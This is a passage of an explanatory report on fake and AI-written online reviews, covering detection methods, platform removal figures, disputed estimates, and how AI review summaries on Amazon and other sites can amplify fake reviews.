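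It also uses graph neural networks, which build on the idea of a network of shared reviewers. These represent each account, product or seller as a list of numbers, and repeatedly update each list using the lists of whatever is directly connected to it. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two steps away. A model trained on known cases can then learn which patterns of connection indicate fraud, whereas He and colleagues had to choose their four measures in advance.

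Amazon can see orders, addresses and payment cards, and links between them could reveal that one person is behind several accounts. It cannot directly see the most incriminating payment, the seller's refund to the reviewer, because that goes through PayPal or a similar service. Amazon's description of its methods also gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can judge how many honest reviews it blocks.

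### Proof of purchase and proof of identity

Platforms can also ask reviewers for evidence before they post. Meng and colleagues concluded from their experiments that review systems need reliable proof of purchase.

Requiring proof of purchase makes each fake review more expensive, but many sellers are willing to pay. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports that 93% of the AI-written reviews it found on products' first pages were marked "verified purchase". Honest customers may have used a chatbot to write some of them.

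The requirement also shuts out some honest people. Someone who received the kettle as a gift or bought it in a shop has no order to show. For services, the proof can be sensitive. For example, a patient would have to show a review site that they had visited a particular clinic.

Proof of identity would make it harder for one broker to run hundreds of invented profiles, like those that praised Which?'s fictitious company. It would do little about the refund trade, where reviewers are real people using their own accounts. The brokers who trade in seller accounts could also start trading in verified reviewer accounts.

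Requiring identity documents would place more of the burden on honest critics. The client who complained about a London law firm, and was then offered £300 to remove the review, might have said less if the site had required a passport. A platform can check documents privately and still display a nickname, but the documents it stores would be a target for theft.

Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, one recent Reddit comment at a time and asked who had written it. Working from the text alone, without searching the web, it named the right username for 31% of the comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. Success depended on how much of the person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Another Claude model identified under 2% of texts by authors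 it labeled as unfamiliar.

A customer who has written only a few reviews is therefore probably safe for now, but a columnist who reviews a clinic under a nickname may not be. Rewriting the review with AI only partly hides the author's style, according to the same study, and makes a text detector more likely to flag the review.

### Checking from outside the platform

For several years, shoppers could check Amazon reviews with Fakespot, a free browser tool that rated the reviews' trustworthiness using their wording and the behaviour of reviewers and sellers. According to Morris (2019), in *Amazon Prime Day*, Fakespot's founder, Saoud Khalifah, claimed that it could detect all fraudulent reviews, including those written by people. Nobody could verify this, because there was no list of which reviews were actually fake. A rival checker, ReviewMeta, disputed Fakespot's figures.

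Amazon rejected them too. It argued that outsiders could not tell whether a review was authentic without its data on reviewers, sellers and products, and that companies like Fakespot profited from distrust. Fakespot did sell its services to manufacturers. But Amazon also has a stake in the answer, and it does not publish the data that would settle the dispute.

Mozilla bought Fakespot in 2023 and built a version into its Firefox browser, but closed the service in 2025. The Firefox feature stopped working on 10 June and the website, apps and browser extension on 1 July, according to Neowin's *Mozilla kills Pocket and Fakespot to focus more on Firefox* (2025). Mozilla said the idea had resonated with people but "didn't fit a model we could sustain". Shoppers expect such a tool to be free, and the platforms it criticises are unlikely to pay for it.

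Public data may be more useful for detecting fake reviews than Amazon suggests. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data. Their method found 92.2% of the reviewers they independently knew had been recruited for fake reviews. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it identified, 87 were for products that brokers had advertised in Facebook groups. The other 13 could be mistakes, or could be for products whose sellers found reviewers elsewhere.

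The researchers want regulators, journalists and consumer groups to use the method to hold platforms to account. These groups could do so without a business model like Fakespot's, as long as the platforms keep showing who reviewed what.

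## How many reviews are fake or AI-written

Nobody can count the fake reviews on a large site exactly, because every detection method makes mistakes. Published estimates range from about 3% to 42%, mostly because they measure different things. Some cover reviews that a platform threw out, while others cover reviews still on the site, and some count AI-written text rather than fakes.

Most of the estimates also come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Companies that sell fake-review detection benefit if the problem looks large. Platforms have a reputation to protect, so they tend to announce how many fakes they removed and have little reason to estimate how many they missed.

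### What platforms remove

Trustpilot received 70 million reviews in 2025 and removed 7.8 million as fake, according to *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Google Maps blocked or removed 292 million reviews and published more than a billion, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). Yelp reports its totals every year. Tripadvisor reports its totals every two years, so its latest figures are for 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). Amazon says only that it blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025 and does not report how many reviews it received.

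| Platform and year | Reviews received | Blocked or removed | Share | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million | 23% | Any breach of its review policies |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | Fake reviews |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | About 2.4 million | 11% | Removals by staff and reviews from closed accounts |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | 9% | Fraudulent reviews |
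| Amazon, 2025 | No figure | "Hundreds of millions" | Unknown | Suspected fakes |

Google's share is the highest, probably in part because its count is the broadest. The 95 million reviews it removed in 2021 included more than 60,000 over COVID-related incidents, according to *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021*.

Yelp and Trustpilot both removed 11% of reviews, but for different reasons. Yelp removed 3% of about 21 million reviews in 2024. In 2025 it closed 1.3 million accounts, more than twice as many as the year before, and it says the main cause was a wave of scammers posing as airline phone support. Closing an account removes its reviews too, so much of the jump from 3% to 11% probably comes from removing these scammers' reviews rather than paid positive reviews of restaurants. Yelp's software also did not recommend another 17% of reviews. The reasons include too little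 detail about the visit and a possible conflict of interest, neither of which proves that a review is fake.

At Tripadvisor, just over half of the fraudulent reviews were praise from owners, employees or other people connected to the business. The company also removed 360,000 reviews linked to schemes that reward staff for positive reviews, though some of these may have come from real customers. Six companies, including Amazon, Trustpilot and Tripadvisor, have formed a Coalition for Trusted Reviews to agree on what counts as a fake review, and their totals will not be comparable until they do.

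### What removal totals leave out

A removal total does not show how many fakes are still on the site, because that also depends on what share of fakes the filters catch. Suppose all 7.8 million reviews that Trustpilot removed were fake. If its filters catch 90% of fakes, about 870,000 got through, or 1.4% of the reviews it published. If they catch half, another 7.8 million got through, and one in eight published reviews is fake.

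Some fakes get through. Which? found a business that scored 4.9 from 974 reviews despite a warning on its Trustpilot page for misleading behaviour. Of its five-star ratings, 91% came from people who had never reviewed another business. By comparison, first-time reviewers wrote about a third of all reviews submitted to Trustpilot in 2025, more than 23 million, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). At Tripadvisor, members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024 that had passed the earlier checks, and the company removed 28% of them, NBC DFW reported.

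The number of reviews removed also depends on how many people write them. Google removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the drop to people going out less and so writing fewer reviews. Removals reached 240 million in 2024, according to Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, and rose to 292 million in 2025.

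Trustpilot removed 5.7% of reviews in 2020, a figure that includes harmful reviews as well as fake ones, according to DIGIT. The share was 6.1% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2024, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, and then 11% in 2025. Software accounted for nearly all of the increase in the number of removals. Reviews removed by software rose from about 1.5 million in 2020 to about 7.1 million in 2025, while those removed by staff rose from roughly 650,000 to 700,000.

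Trustpilot presented the rise to 7.4% as a sign that its technology was improving. When it reported 11%, it warned that "bad actors" were using AI to work on a larger scale. Either explanation could account for the numbers. If fakes had stayed at 12% of submissions, the same increase would have appeared if Trustpilot's filters had caught about 60% of them in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. Tripadvisor told NBC DFW that better detection was the bigger reason its own numbers were rising.

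### AI-written reviews on the page

Researchers have to sample published reviews to learn what shoppers see. In 2025, Pangram ran nearly 30,000 front-page Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products through its own detector, which classed 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-written with high confidence (Spero, 2025, *Does Pangram Detect Any AI-Written Reviews on Amazon?*). The share was 5.2% for baby products, 5% for beauty products and 1.7% for gardening products.

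At the 0.5% false positive rate that independent testers measured for Pangram on Amazon reviews, about 150 of the 909 flagged reviews would be human-written. Spero told ABC News that some AI-written reviews rise to the top of Amazon's results because they are so detailed, so front pages may contain more of them than the rest of the site. But best-selling products gain the least from fake reviews, which may make such reviews less common in this sample.

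Researchers can also allow for a detector's mistakes by running it on reviews from before ChatGPT. Knight and colleagues did this for their Amazon and Yelp reviews with ZeroGPT, another commercial detector. Before ChatGPT's release, it flagged about 3% of the Amazon reviews of cameras and related products and 1.5% of the Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants, which the researchers attribute mainly to false positives. By the summer of 2023, it flagged about 6% of the Amazon reviews. The Yelp share peaked at about 3.5% in early 2023 and then fell to about 2.3%.

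The same comparison weakens a claim from the detector company Originality.ai. Lambert's *AI Walmart Reviews Surged by 80.8%* reports that the share of AI reviews rose from 4.31% in 2019 to 7.79% in 2023. Hardly anybody was writing reviews with AI in 2019, so nearly all of the 4.31% must be detector errors. The share had already risen to 5.4% by 2022, and it was 7.75% in 2024. The reviews appear to be of Walmart's phone app rather than its products.

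*AI Content in Amazon Reviews*, an earlier study by Gillham, the same company's founder, reports that the share of AI-written reviews has increased 400% since ChatGPT's release, from a base of 2%. The later share is 8% if he meant that it quadrupled, or 10% if he meant that it grew by four times its original size. He tested only about 2,000 reviews, so the later figure may be based on a few dozen flagged ones.

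| Reviews tested | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cameras, 2022 to 2023 (Knight and colleagues) | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Yelp restaurants, 2022 to 2023 (Knight and colleagues) | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |
| Walmart app, 2022 to 2024 (Lambert) | 5.4% | 7.75% | 2.4 points |
| Amazon products, from 2022 (Gillham) | 2% | 8% or 10% | 6 or 8 points |

The increase is a better guide to AI use than the share flagged afterwards, although it is slightly too low because detectors also miss some AI text. However, Knight and Lambert both left out short reviews, and almost a quarter of the Yelp reviews were too short to test. Knight's team found that AI-written reviews are rarely very short, so they probably make up a smaller share of all reviews than of the reviews tested.

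Two platforms also count the AI-written reviews they catch. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 in 2025, about 2% of the reviews it received. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7%. Both object to AI-written text even in genuine reviews, so these totals include some by honest customers who asked a chatbot for help.

### Praise, complaints and verified purchases

In Pangram's sample, 74% of the AI-written reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written ones, and 10% gave one star, compared with 21%. By these figures, AI wrote nearly 4% of the five-star reviews and about 1.5% of the one-star reviews. Deleting all 909 AI-written reviews would lower the share of five-star reviews only from about 59.5% to 59%, so they have little effect on ratings across the whole sample. Pangram warns that AI reviews could be inflating product ratings, and the effect could be large for a single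 product if its seller bought a batch.

Knight and colleagues, however, found that flagged and unflagged reviews had similar star ratings on both sites in 2023. Gillham found AI text about 1.3 times as often in one- and five-star reviews as in two- to four-star reviews. Lerman and colleagues found that unverified Trustpilot reviews became more negative after OpenAI released new models. People may therefore be using AI more for praise on Amazon and more for complaints on Trustpilot, though each pattern comes from a single study.

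The shift that Lerman's team measured is also small in absolute terms. Their sample contained about 56,000 unverified reviews a week, so a rise of 0.34 percentage points in the one-star share would take roughly 200 to 300 extra one-star reviews a week. The researchers say they cannot estimate how common AI-written reviews are overall, because they measured only the change around each release.

Even before those releases, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company, and their share of one-star ratings was 26 percentage points higher. This gap is not a measure of fake complaints, because unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous and businesses may invite their satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

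Because 93% of AI-written reviews were marked "verified purchase", Pangram concluded that the mark is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but it did not report how many human-written reviews had the mark. If that share is also about 93%, the mark does not help distinguish AI-written reviews from human-written ones. Gillham found that verified reviews were 1.4 times less likely to be AI-written. Both results could be right if about 95% of all front-page reviews are verified.

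### Estimates of fake reviews

The largest study of fake reviews comes from The Transparency Company, a technology company and watchdog group that detects them with its own software. In 2024 it analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. In *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews*, it classed nearly 14%, or about 10 million, as "highly suspicious or likely fake". ABC News reported that the company was also highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3%, were partly or entirely AI-written.

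The software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how often it flags genuine reviews. If it caught 80% of fakes but also flagged 10% of genuine reviews, the true share of fakes would be below 6%. The sample is also not typical of marketplaces, because people can review such services without buying anything, which makes fakes cheaper to post.

A 2023 study for the British government estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms, where independent sellers trade, were fake. This estimate is more relevant to Amazon or eBay, but the study came out within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about AI's role.

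The Transparency Company's figures suggest that people were still writing most fake reviews in 2024. Even if all 2.3 million AI-written reviews were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the 10 million fake reviews. At Tripadvisor, AI-written reviews would be at most 8% of fraudulent reviews. Both shares could be too low, because software misses some AI text.

The company also reported that AI-written reviews had grown by 80% a month since June 2023. This rate cannot have lasted long, because a year of it would multiply the monthly number by more than 1,100. For the total to reach 2.3 million after that year, there would have been fewer than 900 AI-written reviews nationwide in the first month, yet the company told ABC News that they had begun to appear "in large numbers" in mid-2023.

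In an interview for *Fake AI Reviews Are Ruining Google. What Can We Do?* (Ellis, 2025), the company's founder, Curtis Boyd, went further and forecast that AI-assisted reviews could outnumber human ones by the end of 2026. The forecast is hard to test because detectors might not recognise many AI-assisted reviews. Still, the 2% that Yelp filtered out in 2025 is far below half.

### Figures without a traceable study

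The highest figures are also the hardest to trace. Crawde AI's *Why 42% of Amazon Reviews Are Fake in 2026* attributes its number to "a recent study" without identifying the study, its researchers or the reviews they examined. The article says that 42% of reviews on "major e-commerce platforms" showed signs of manipulation, but its title says that 42% of Amazon reviews are fake. The article also promotes a tool its author built to check Amazon reviews.

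Jenkins (2026), in *How fake reviews and spam are hurting your AI search visibility*, writes that 30% of all online reviews are "either fake or AI-generated", and credits the figure to a marketing firm. As worded, the figure combines two overlapping groups. Jenkins was writing for a company that offers businesses a check on how often AI recommends them.

Journal of Cyber Policy's *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024), a press release from Originality.ai, uses the 31.5% figure for likely fake reviews in its headline but for likely AI-generated reviews in its opening paragraph. An AI-generated share of 31.5% would be ten times what Pangram found on Amazon several months later.

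Qualifications also get lost when people repeat these figures. The Transparency Company called its 10 million reviews highly suspicious or likely fake, but McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025), a text for students, says the study found that more than 10 million "were fake". Fortune (2023) wrote that fake reviews affect 15% to 40% of reviews on Amazon, and credited the range to "reports". Without the original study, a reader cannot tell whether any of these numbers counts products or reviews, or fake reviews or AI-written ones.

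### The range and the direction

The evidence is consistent with AI having written roughly 1% to 8% of published reviews that are long enough to test. In the larger samples, the estimated average is about 3% or less, with higher shares in some categories. None of these samples is newer than mid-2025, and chatbots have improved since then. AI use clearly rose after ChatGPT's release, but not steadily. The share fell back on Yelp during 2023 and levelled off for the Walmart app in 2024.

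Estimates for fake reviews vary more and are less certain. The British and Transparency Company estimates put them at about 10% to 14% of published reviews, but the true share could be as low as a few per cent because the error rates are unknown. It is probably higher for new products and for services that require no purchase. Trustpilot's figures show that the share of reviews it rejects has nearly doubled since 2023, but not whether its readers now see more fakes.

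## AI summaries of customer reviews

Few shoppers would read 5,000 reviews of one product, so many platforms generate a review summary and show it above the reviews. The summary is a short text or list of themes drawn from many reviews. If a tenth of the reviews are fake, they could account for a tenth of the summary, or far more or less, depending on how the software combines reviews.

### How Amazon makes a summary

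Amazon introduced AI review summaries in August 2023, at first for some mobile shoppers in the United States, and said it would use only reviews from verified purchases. Hadero and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Amazon’s new fake reviews solution* that on the same day Amazon announced two lawsuits against brokers it accused of encouraging fake reviews.

Amazon's engineers described the system in a post that HKU SPACE AI Hub reprinted as *Going beyond AI assistants*. Most of the steps use older, cheaper kinds of machine learning. Keyword software finds the features that many reviews mention, such as a television device's picture quality or remote control. Another model classifies the reviews that mention each feature as positive or negative about it. Amazon then gives each feature one label: a green tick for positive, an orange minus sign for negative or grey for neutral. Finally, a small language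 model, which costs less to run than the models behind leading chatbots, turns the features and labels into a paragraph.

Amazon prepares the summaries in batches and updates them as new reviews arrive. Shoppers can tap a theme to see how many reviews mention it positively or negatively and read some examples, according to Amazon's *New AI-Generated Customer Review Highlights* (2023).

Because the language model works from themes that other software has already chosen, it has little opportunity to invent a fault, but it also cannot correct an unrepresentative list. The choice of themes therefore matters most. A simple average of star ratings gives each of n reviews the same weight. In a summary based on themes, a review's weight depends on how many of the chosen themes it mentions. If review i mentions kᵢ of them, then roughly:

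$$\text{weight in the average} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{weight in the summary} = \frac{k_i}{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n}$$

A review that mentions three themes counts three times, and one that mentions none doesn't count at all.

Best Buy's AI review summaries include both themes and a paragraph, as Amazon's do, while Yelp shows only themes and Apple's App Store only a paragraph, according to Zhai and Ching's *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026). Tripadvisor writes a paragraph about a hotel and gives one-word verdicts on features such as its location, with links to the reviews behind them. The car retailer CarMax and the electronics shop Newegg list only positive points, according to *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues. Of the two, only Newegg labels its summary as AI-generated.

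### An illustration with ten reviews

Suppose a kettle has ten reviews, three of them fake. The fakes all give five stars and say the kettle is easy to use, good value and nice to look at. The seven honest reviewers give it 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 stars, and mostly write about different things. Suppose the software shows a theme if at least three reviews mention it. Amazon's system is more complicated than this invented example.

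| Theme | Fake reviews mentioning it | Honest reviews mentioning it | Positive and negative mentions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 3 | 1 | 4 and 0 | Positive |
| Value | 3 | 1 | 3 and 1 | Positive |
| Appearance | 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 | Positive |
| Leaks | 0 | 2 | 0 and 2 | Not shown |

Of the other three honest reviewers, one mentions fast boiling, one a short cord and one a taste of plastic. The summary therefore says customers like the kettle's ease of use, value and appearance. Fake reviews make up 30% of the total but account for nine of the 11 mentions of those themes, or 82%.

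The fakes also raise the star average from 2.7 to 3.4, but a shopper who sees 3.4 stars still has reason to hesitate. The summary contains no complaints. If one more honest customer had reported a leak, leaks would have appeared as a theme with a minus sign. Such fakes can hide scattered complaints more easily than a fault that many people report.

### Do fake reviews share more themes?

Zhai and Ching tested whether something similar happens on Amazon. They expected fake reviews to resemble one another because people who have not used a product can only praise it in general terms, while real owners describe their own experiences with it.

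The text comparison used older Amazon reviews from an archive that Brett Hollenbeck had compiled from several studies. Hollenbeck is one of the UCLA economists behind the network method for finding review buyers. A review counted as fake if it gave five stars, praised a product the network method identified as a likely review buyer, and came from an account another study identified as a likely fake reviewer.

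The fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the other reviews. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also scored them as slightly more positive than honest five-star reviews, with an average of 4.66 out of 5 compared with 4.57. Zhai and Ching then used a language model to represent each review's meaning as a list of numbers, and measured how close the lists were. The fakes were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.17 for the other reviews and 0.19 for honest five-star ones.

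They also ran a clustering program, like those in common keyword software, to group reviews by theme. It placed 50% of the fakes in a group, compared with 42% of the other reviews and 44% of the honest five-star reviews. When they repeated the test with a different model to represent meaning, the figures were 67% for fakes and 65% for honest five-star reviews, a difference that could be chance. The evidence is therefore fairly good that fakes share more themes than reviews in general, but weaker that they share more than honest five-star reviews do.

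### Themes on Amazon's own pages

As far as outsiders know, Amazon does not use this clustering program, so in September 2025 Zhai and Ching collected Amazon's actual summaries for 16,921 products from the first seven pages of results for 163 popular searches.

The researchers could not tell which reviews were fake, so they used proxies. For products with few fakes, they used those sold by Amazon itself, about 30% of the sample, because earlier research had found that Amazon almost never buys reviews. For products with more fakes, they used grades from RateBud, a commercial website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews from A to F. They treated the roughly 1,900 products graded C or below as suspect.

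The themes in Amazon's review summaries had 33 mentions per 100 reviews for goods Amazon sells itself and 45 for other sellers' goods. Products that RateBud graded as suspect had 74 mentions per 100 reviews, and the rest had 40. Amazon showed at most eight themes per product, which might have hidden some themes of popular products, but smaller gaps remained among products with fewer than eight themes.

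Part of the difference could arise because some customers leave only a star rating, which Amazon has allowed since 2019. If Zhai and Ching's totals include those ratings, products whose customers mostly leave only stars will have few mentions per review, while paid reviewers nearly always have to write something.

Using RateBud's grades also risks circular reasoning. The site bases them partly on the text of a product's reviews and whether its ratings look natural. If it marks down products for generic, glowing reviews, it is unsurprising that products with low grades have them. The comparison with Amazon's own goods avoids this problem but has another, because Amazon chooses what to stock and may prefer established brands with different customers.

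### The tone of the summaries

Zhai and Ching next measured how positive each summary was by scoring its theme labels as 1, 0 or −1 and taking the average. They also used GPT-4.1 to estimate, from the paragraph alone, how many stars a reader would expect the product to have. They then compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results, controlling for the average rating and how widely the ratings varied.

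| Comparison | Theme labels, from −1 to 1 | Paragraph, in stars | Paragraph minus average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold by Amazon, against all others | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Suspect products, against others not sold by Amazon | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.09 |

The differences in both comparisons are in the direction the theory predicts. All six are statistically significant but small. If each product has eight themes, a difference of 0.04 in the labels amounts to moving one label by one step, such as from neutral to positive, in about one of every three products. An analysis of the paragraphs with a second language model showed the same pattern.

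The paper also checks whether the differences depend on price. Expensive products should have fewer fake reviews, because the seller usually has to refund the reviewer's purchase. Among products above about $100, the differences between Amazon's goods and other sellers' goods in tone and in the share of reviews behind the themes disappeared. This is the best evidence that fake reviews are responsible for these differences, because most other differences between the two groups would not vanish at higher prices. It is not conclusive, since buyers of expensive goods may also write more carefully, whoever the seller is.

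This evidence doesn't directly show that the summaries give fake reviews extra weight. Fake five-star reviews are worded more positively than honest ones with the same rating, so a summary that weighted every review equally would also sound more positive than the star ratings suggest. Only Amazon has the data to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Sales before and after

If AI summaries make products with fake reviews look better than they are, those products should have sold better after Amazon introduced the summaries. Zhai and Ching used Keepa's records of sales ranks from 2022 to 2024, in which a lower number means higher sales.

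After August 2023, the rank numbers of Amazon's own products rose by about 10% relative to other products, and those of suspect products fell by about 20%. On average, an Amazon product ranked 1,000th would have slipped to about 1,100th, and a suspect product ranked 1,000th would have climbed to about 800th. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of error from about 1% to 22% for Amazon's products and from 6% to 33% for suspect ones.

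The two kinds of product had followed similar trends in the six months before the launch, which makes it less likely that suspect products were already gaining. But the test compares the two kinds before and after the launch, not products with and without summaries, so anything else that helped independent sellers after August 2023 would produce the same result. Amazon also showed the first summaries to only some mobile shoppers, so the launch date marks the start of a gradual change.

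The choice of products could have exaggerated the gain. All of them appeared in search results in September 2025, so a suspect product whose sales had collapsed by then would probably be missing. Cheap products from little-known sellers may come and go faster than the goods Amazon stocks, in which case the suspect group is more skewed toward products that kept selling. It also seems unlikely that a difference of a tenth of a star in a summary's tone could change sales ranks by 20%. The evidence on the summaries' tone is therefore more convincing than the evidence on sales.

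### Do summaries change what people buy?

Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, compared 3,781 Amazon products with and without summaries between February 2023 and February 2024. They found that summaries increased purchases, as measured by sales rank. The effect was stronger for products with higher average ratings and products whose customers disagreed more. They correctly treat the launch as outside the sellers' control, but Amazon chose which products got summaries and may have started with ones it expected to do well.

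In *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025) report an experiment on the travel site Trip.com, where summaries of hotel reviews raised the purchase rate. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Summaries increased orders more when they told readers something the reviews did not make obvious. However, shoppers who read fewer reviews have fewer chances to notice suspiciously similar ones.

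An increase in purchases does not show that customers are choosing better products. Li, Li and colleagues, in *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?*, distinguish a convenience effect, which saves people reading time, from a filtering effect, which helps them choose. A summary that left out complaints about a leaking lid would also increase sales, so researchers would need data on returns or later ratings to tell helpful summaries from flattering ones.

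Choi and colleagues tested different kinds of summary on an Asian car-shopping site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Over nine months, they randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups. One group saw no summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary or one with only positive points, which the site labelled as AI-generated, labelled as written by a human editor, or left unlabelled.

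The group shown a balanced summary labelled as AI-generated bought 38 cars, compared with 70 for the same kind of summary without a label and 60 for no summary. Yet the label increased requests for a dealer appointment from 2.5% to 3.0% of cars viewed. The researchers suggest that people trust an AI summary because they believe it covers many reviews, so its praise encourages them to enquire and its criticisms put them off when they come to pay.

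The AI label did no such harm when the summary had only positive points, and that group bought 87 cars. A site that earns money on each sale therefore has a reason to leave out the negatives. The purchase numbers are small, though, and results for cars may not apply to products such as kettles.

### A summary that turns a bad review into a good one

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) examined language models that summarise a text directly, without Amazon's separate step for choosing themes. Averaged across the models, summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases, they gave extra prominence to material from the beginning of the text. If a platform fed a model a long list of reviews, their order could therefore affect the summary.

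Researchers recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The difference is 32 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes it as "32% more likely".

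The gap is large partly because the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that a model had turned into positive ones, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. It shows the effect a badly distorted summary can have, not the effect of a typical one. The models also included GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, according to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*. Live Science's headline also mentions a 60% hallucination rate, but in the paper that figure comes from questions about events after the models' training data ended, not from the summaries.

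### Effects on the next reviews

Summaries also affect what later customers write, and therefore the reviews that future summaries are based on. Tripadvisor introduced its summaries for some hotels in November 2023, while Expedia had none. *The Effect of Review Summary*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, used this difference to compare reviews of the same 619 American hotels on both sites in the three months before and after the introduction. Improvements at a hotel should affect reviews on both sites and so not distort the comparison, but any other change that Tripadvisor made in those months would distort it.

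Relative to Expedia, the number of new Tripadvisor reviews fell by 18% and the average rating rose by 0.056 stars. The lost reviews were mainly strongly negative, particularly for lower-status hotels. Perhaps angry guests feel less need to post a complaint that is already in the summary. A few missing complaints could explain the higher rating. If a hotel averages 4.3 stars from 100 reviews, losing two one-star reviews raises its average to about 4.37.

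Cheng and colleagues also found that later reviews became more like the summaries, mostly because inexperienced reviewers imitated them. In the kettle example, an honest buyer who reads that customers like how easy the kettle is to use might mention that instead of the leak. The fake reviews would then influence honest ones as well.

Reviewers may also react in the opposite way. Gao, Wan and Li (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, treat a summary as a benchmark that reviewers try to differ from so that they add something new. The reaction could vary with reviewers' experience, since Cheng's imitators were mostly beginners.

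Summaries also draw attention to the reviews they quote or link to. Lim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *When AI Selects Reviews*, found that these reviews received significantly more "helpful" votes. This may be because the software chooses reviews that readers would have liked anyway, but a fake review it selected would probably gain votes too.

### Too positive or too negative

Studies disagree on whether summaries are more positive or more negative than the reviews they are based on. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 reviews. Using VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), they found that the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and for those with few reviews, where travellers most need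 a warning.

Some of this gap may come from how VADER works. It adds up the scores of positive and negative words, so a text with many positive words scores close to 1 even if it includes a complaint. Nine reviews that score 0.9 and one that scores −0.9 average 0.72, while a fair summary of all ten could score above 0.9. Hotels with mixed reviews would show the largest gap for the same reason.

Summaries can also have the opposite problem of giving too much weight to a few negative comments, according to Shopifreaks' *AI now decides which product reviews shoppers see and how they read* (2026), a digest of a Business Insider article by Emily Stewart. Zhai and Ching's results are consistent with this, since their estimates imply that Amazon's average paragraph read about a quarter of a star worse than the product's actual rating. The paragraphs for suspect products were less harsh, but still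 no more positive than the products' ratings. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model used to rate the paragraphs, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the size of either gap.

Choosing themes by how often people mention them can make a summary too negative or too positive. Suppose 1,000 people review a box of tennis balls, and 30 mention the smell, 28 of them to complain. If the software picks smell as a theme, it marks the smell as negative, although 97% of the reviewers didn't mention it. Reviewers seldom mention smell when there is nothing wrong with it. Themes such as ease of use are more likely to be biased toward praise, because a paid reviewer with nothing specific to say can always praise them.

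The effect of summaries may also depend on the type of product. Stewart cites studies in which summaries made people more willing to buy electronics and appliances but had no effect for restaurants and hotels. The Trip.com experiment did find an effect for hotels, but it measured purchases on one site rather than willingness to buy.

### Giving fakes less weight

Amazon's main safeguard, using only verified purchases, does not exclude paid reviewers who ordered the product and got a refund.

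Better screening before the summary is written would help more, because a fake review that Amazon removes affects neither the themes nor the star average. But some fakes will always get through, and the summary may magnify those. Zhai and Ching argue that more accurate summarising software would make the bias worse, because fakes share themes and better software would detect those themes more reliably.

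Platforms could instead weight each mention by the reviewer's credibility, using evidence such as the networks of shared reviewers that He and colleagues studied. Suppose the three kettle fakes count for a fifth of a review each. Ease of use and value then have 1.6 mentions each and appearance has 0.6, while leaks still has 2 and becomes the leading theme. If the system wrongly suspected an honest customer, their review would count for less in the summary but would stay on the page.

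Another option is to give less weight to reviews that closely resemble one another. That would work against the fake kettle reviews, but it could also affect honest reviews that describe the same problem. If 40 customers write that the lid leaks, their agreement is useful information, and a filter based only on wording could discount it.

Correcting the language model that writes the summary is less promising. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods for reducing bias and found that some worked against particular problems. But one method that slightly reduced changes in tone also made the model favour the beginning of the text more, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*.

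A simpler change would be to show how many reviews support each theme next to its label. Amazon already shows these counts to shoppers who tap a theme. A label such as "28 of 1,000 reviews mention a bad smell" would stop a rare complaint from looking common. This would help less with the kettle, because nine of the 11 mentions come from fake reviews and the count would make the praise look well supported.

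## Shopping assistants that read listings and reviews

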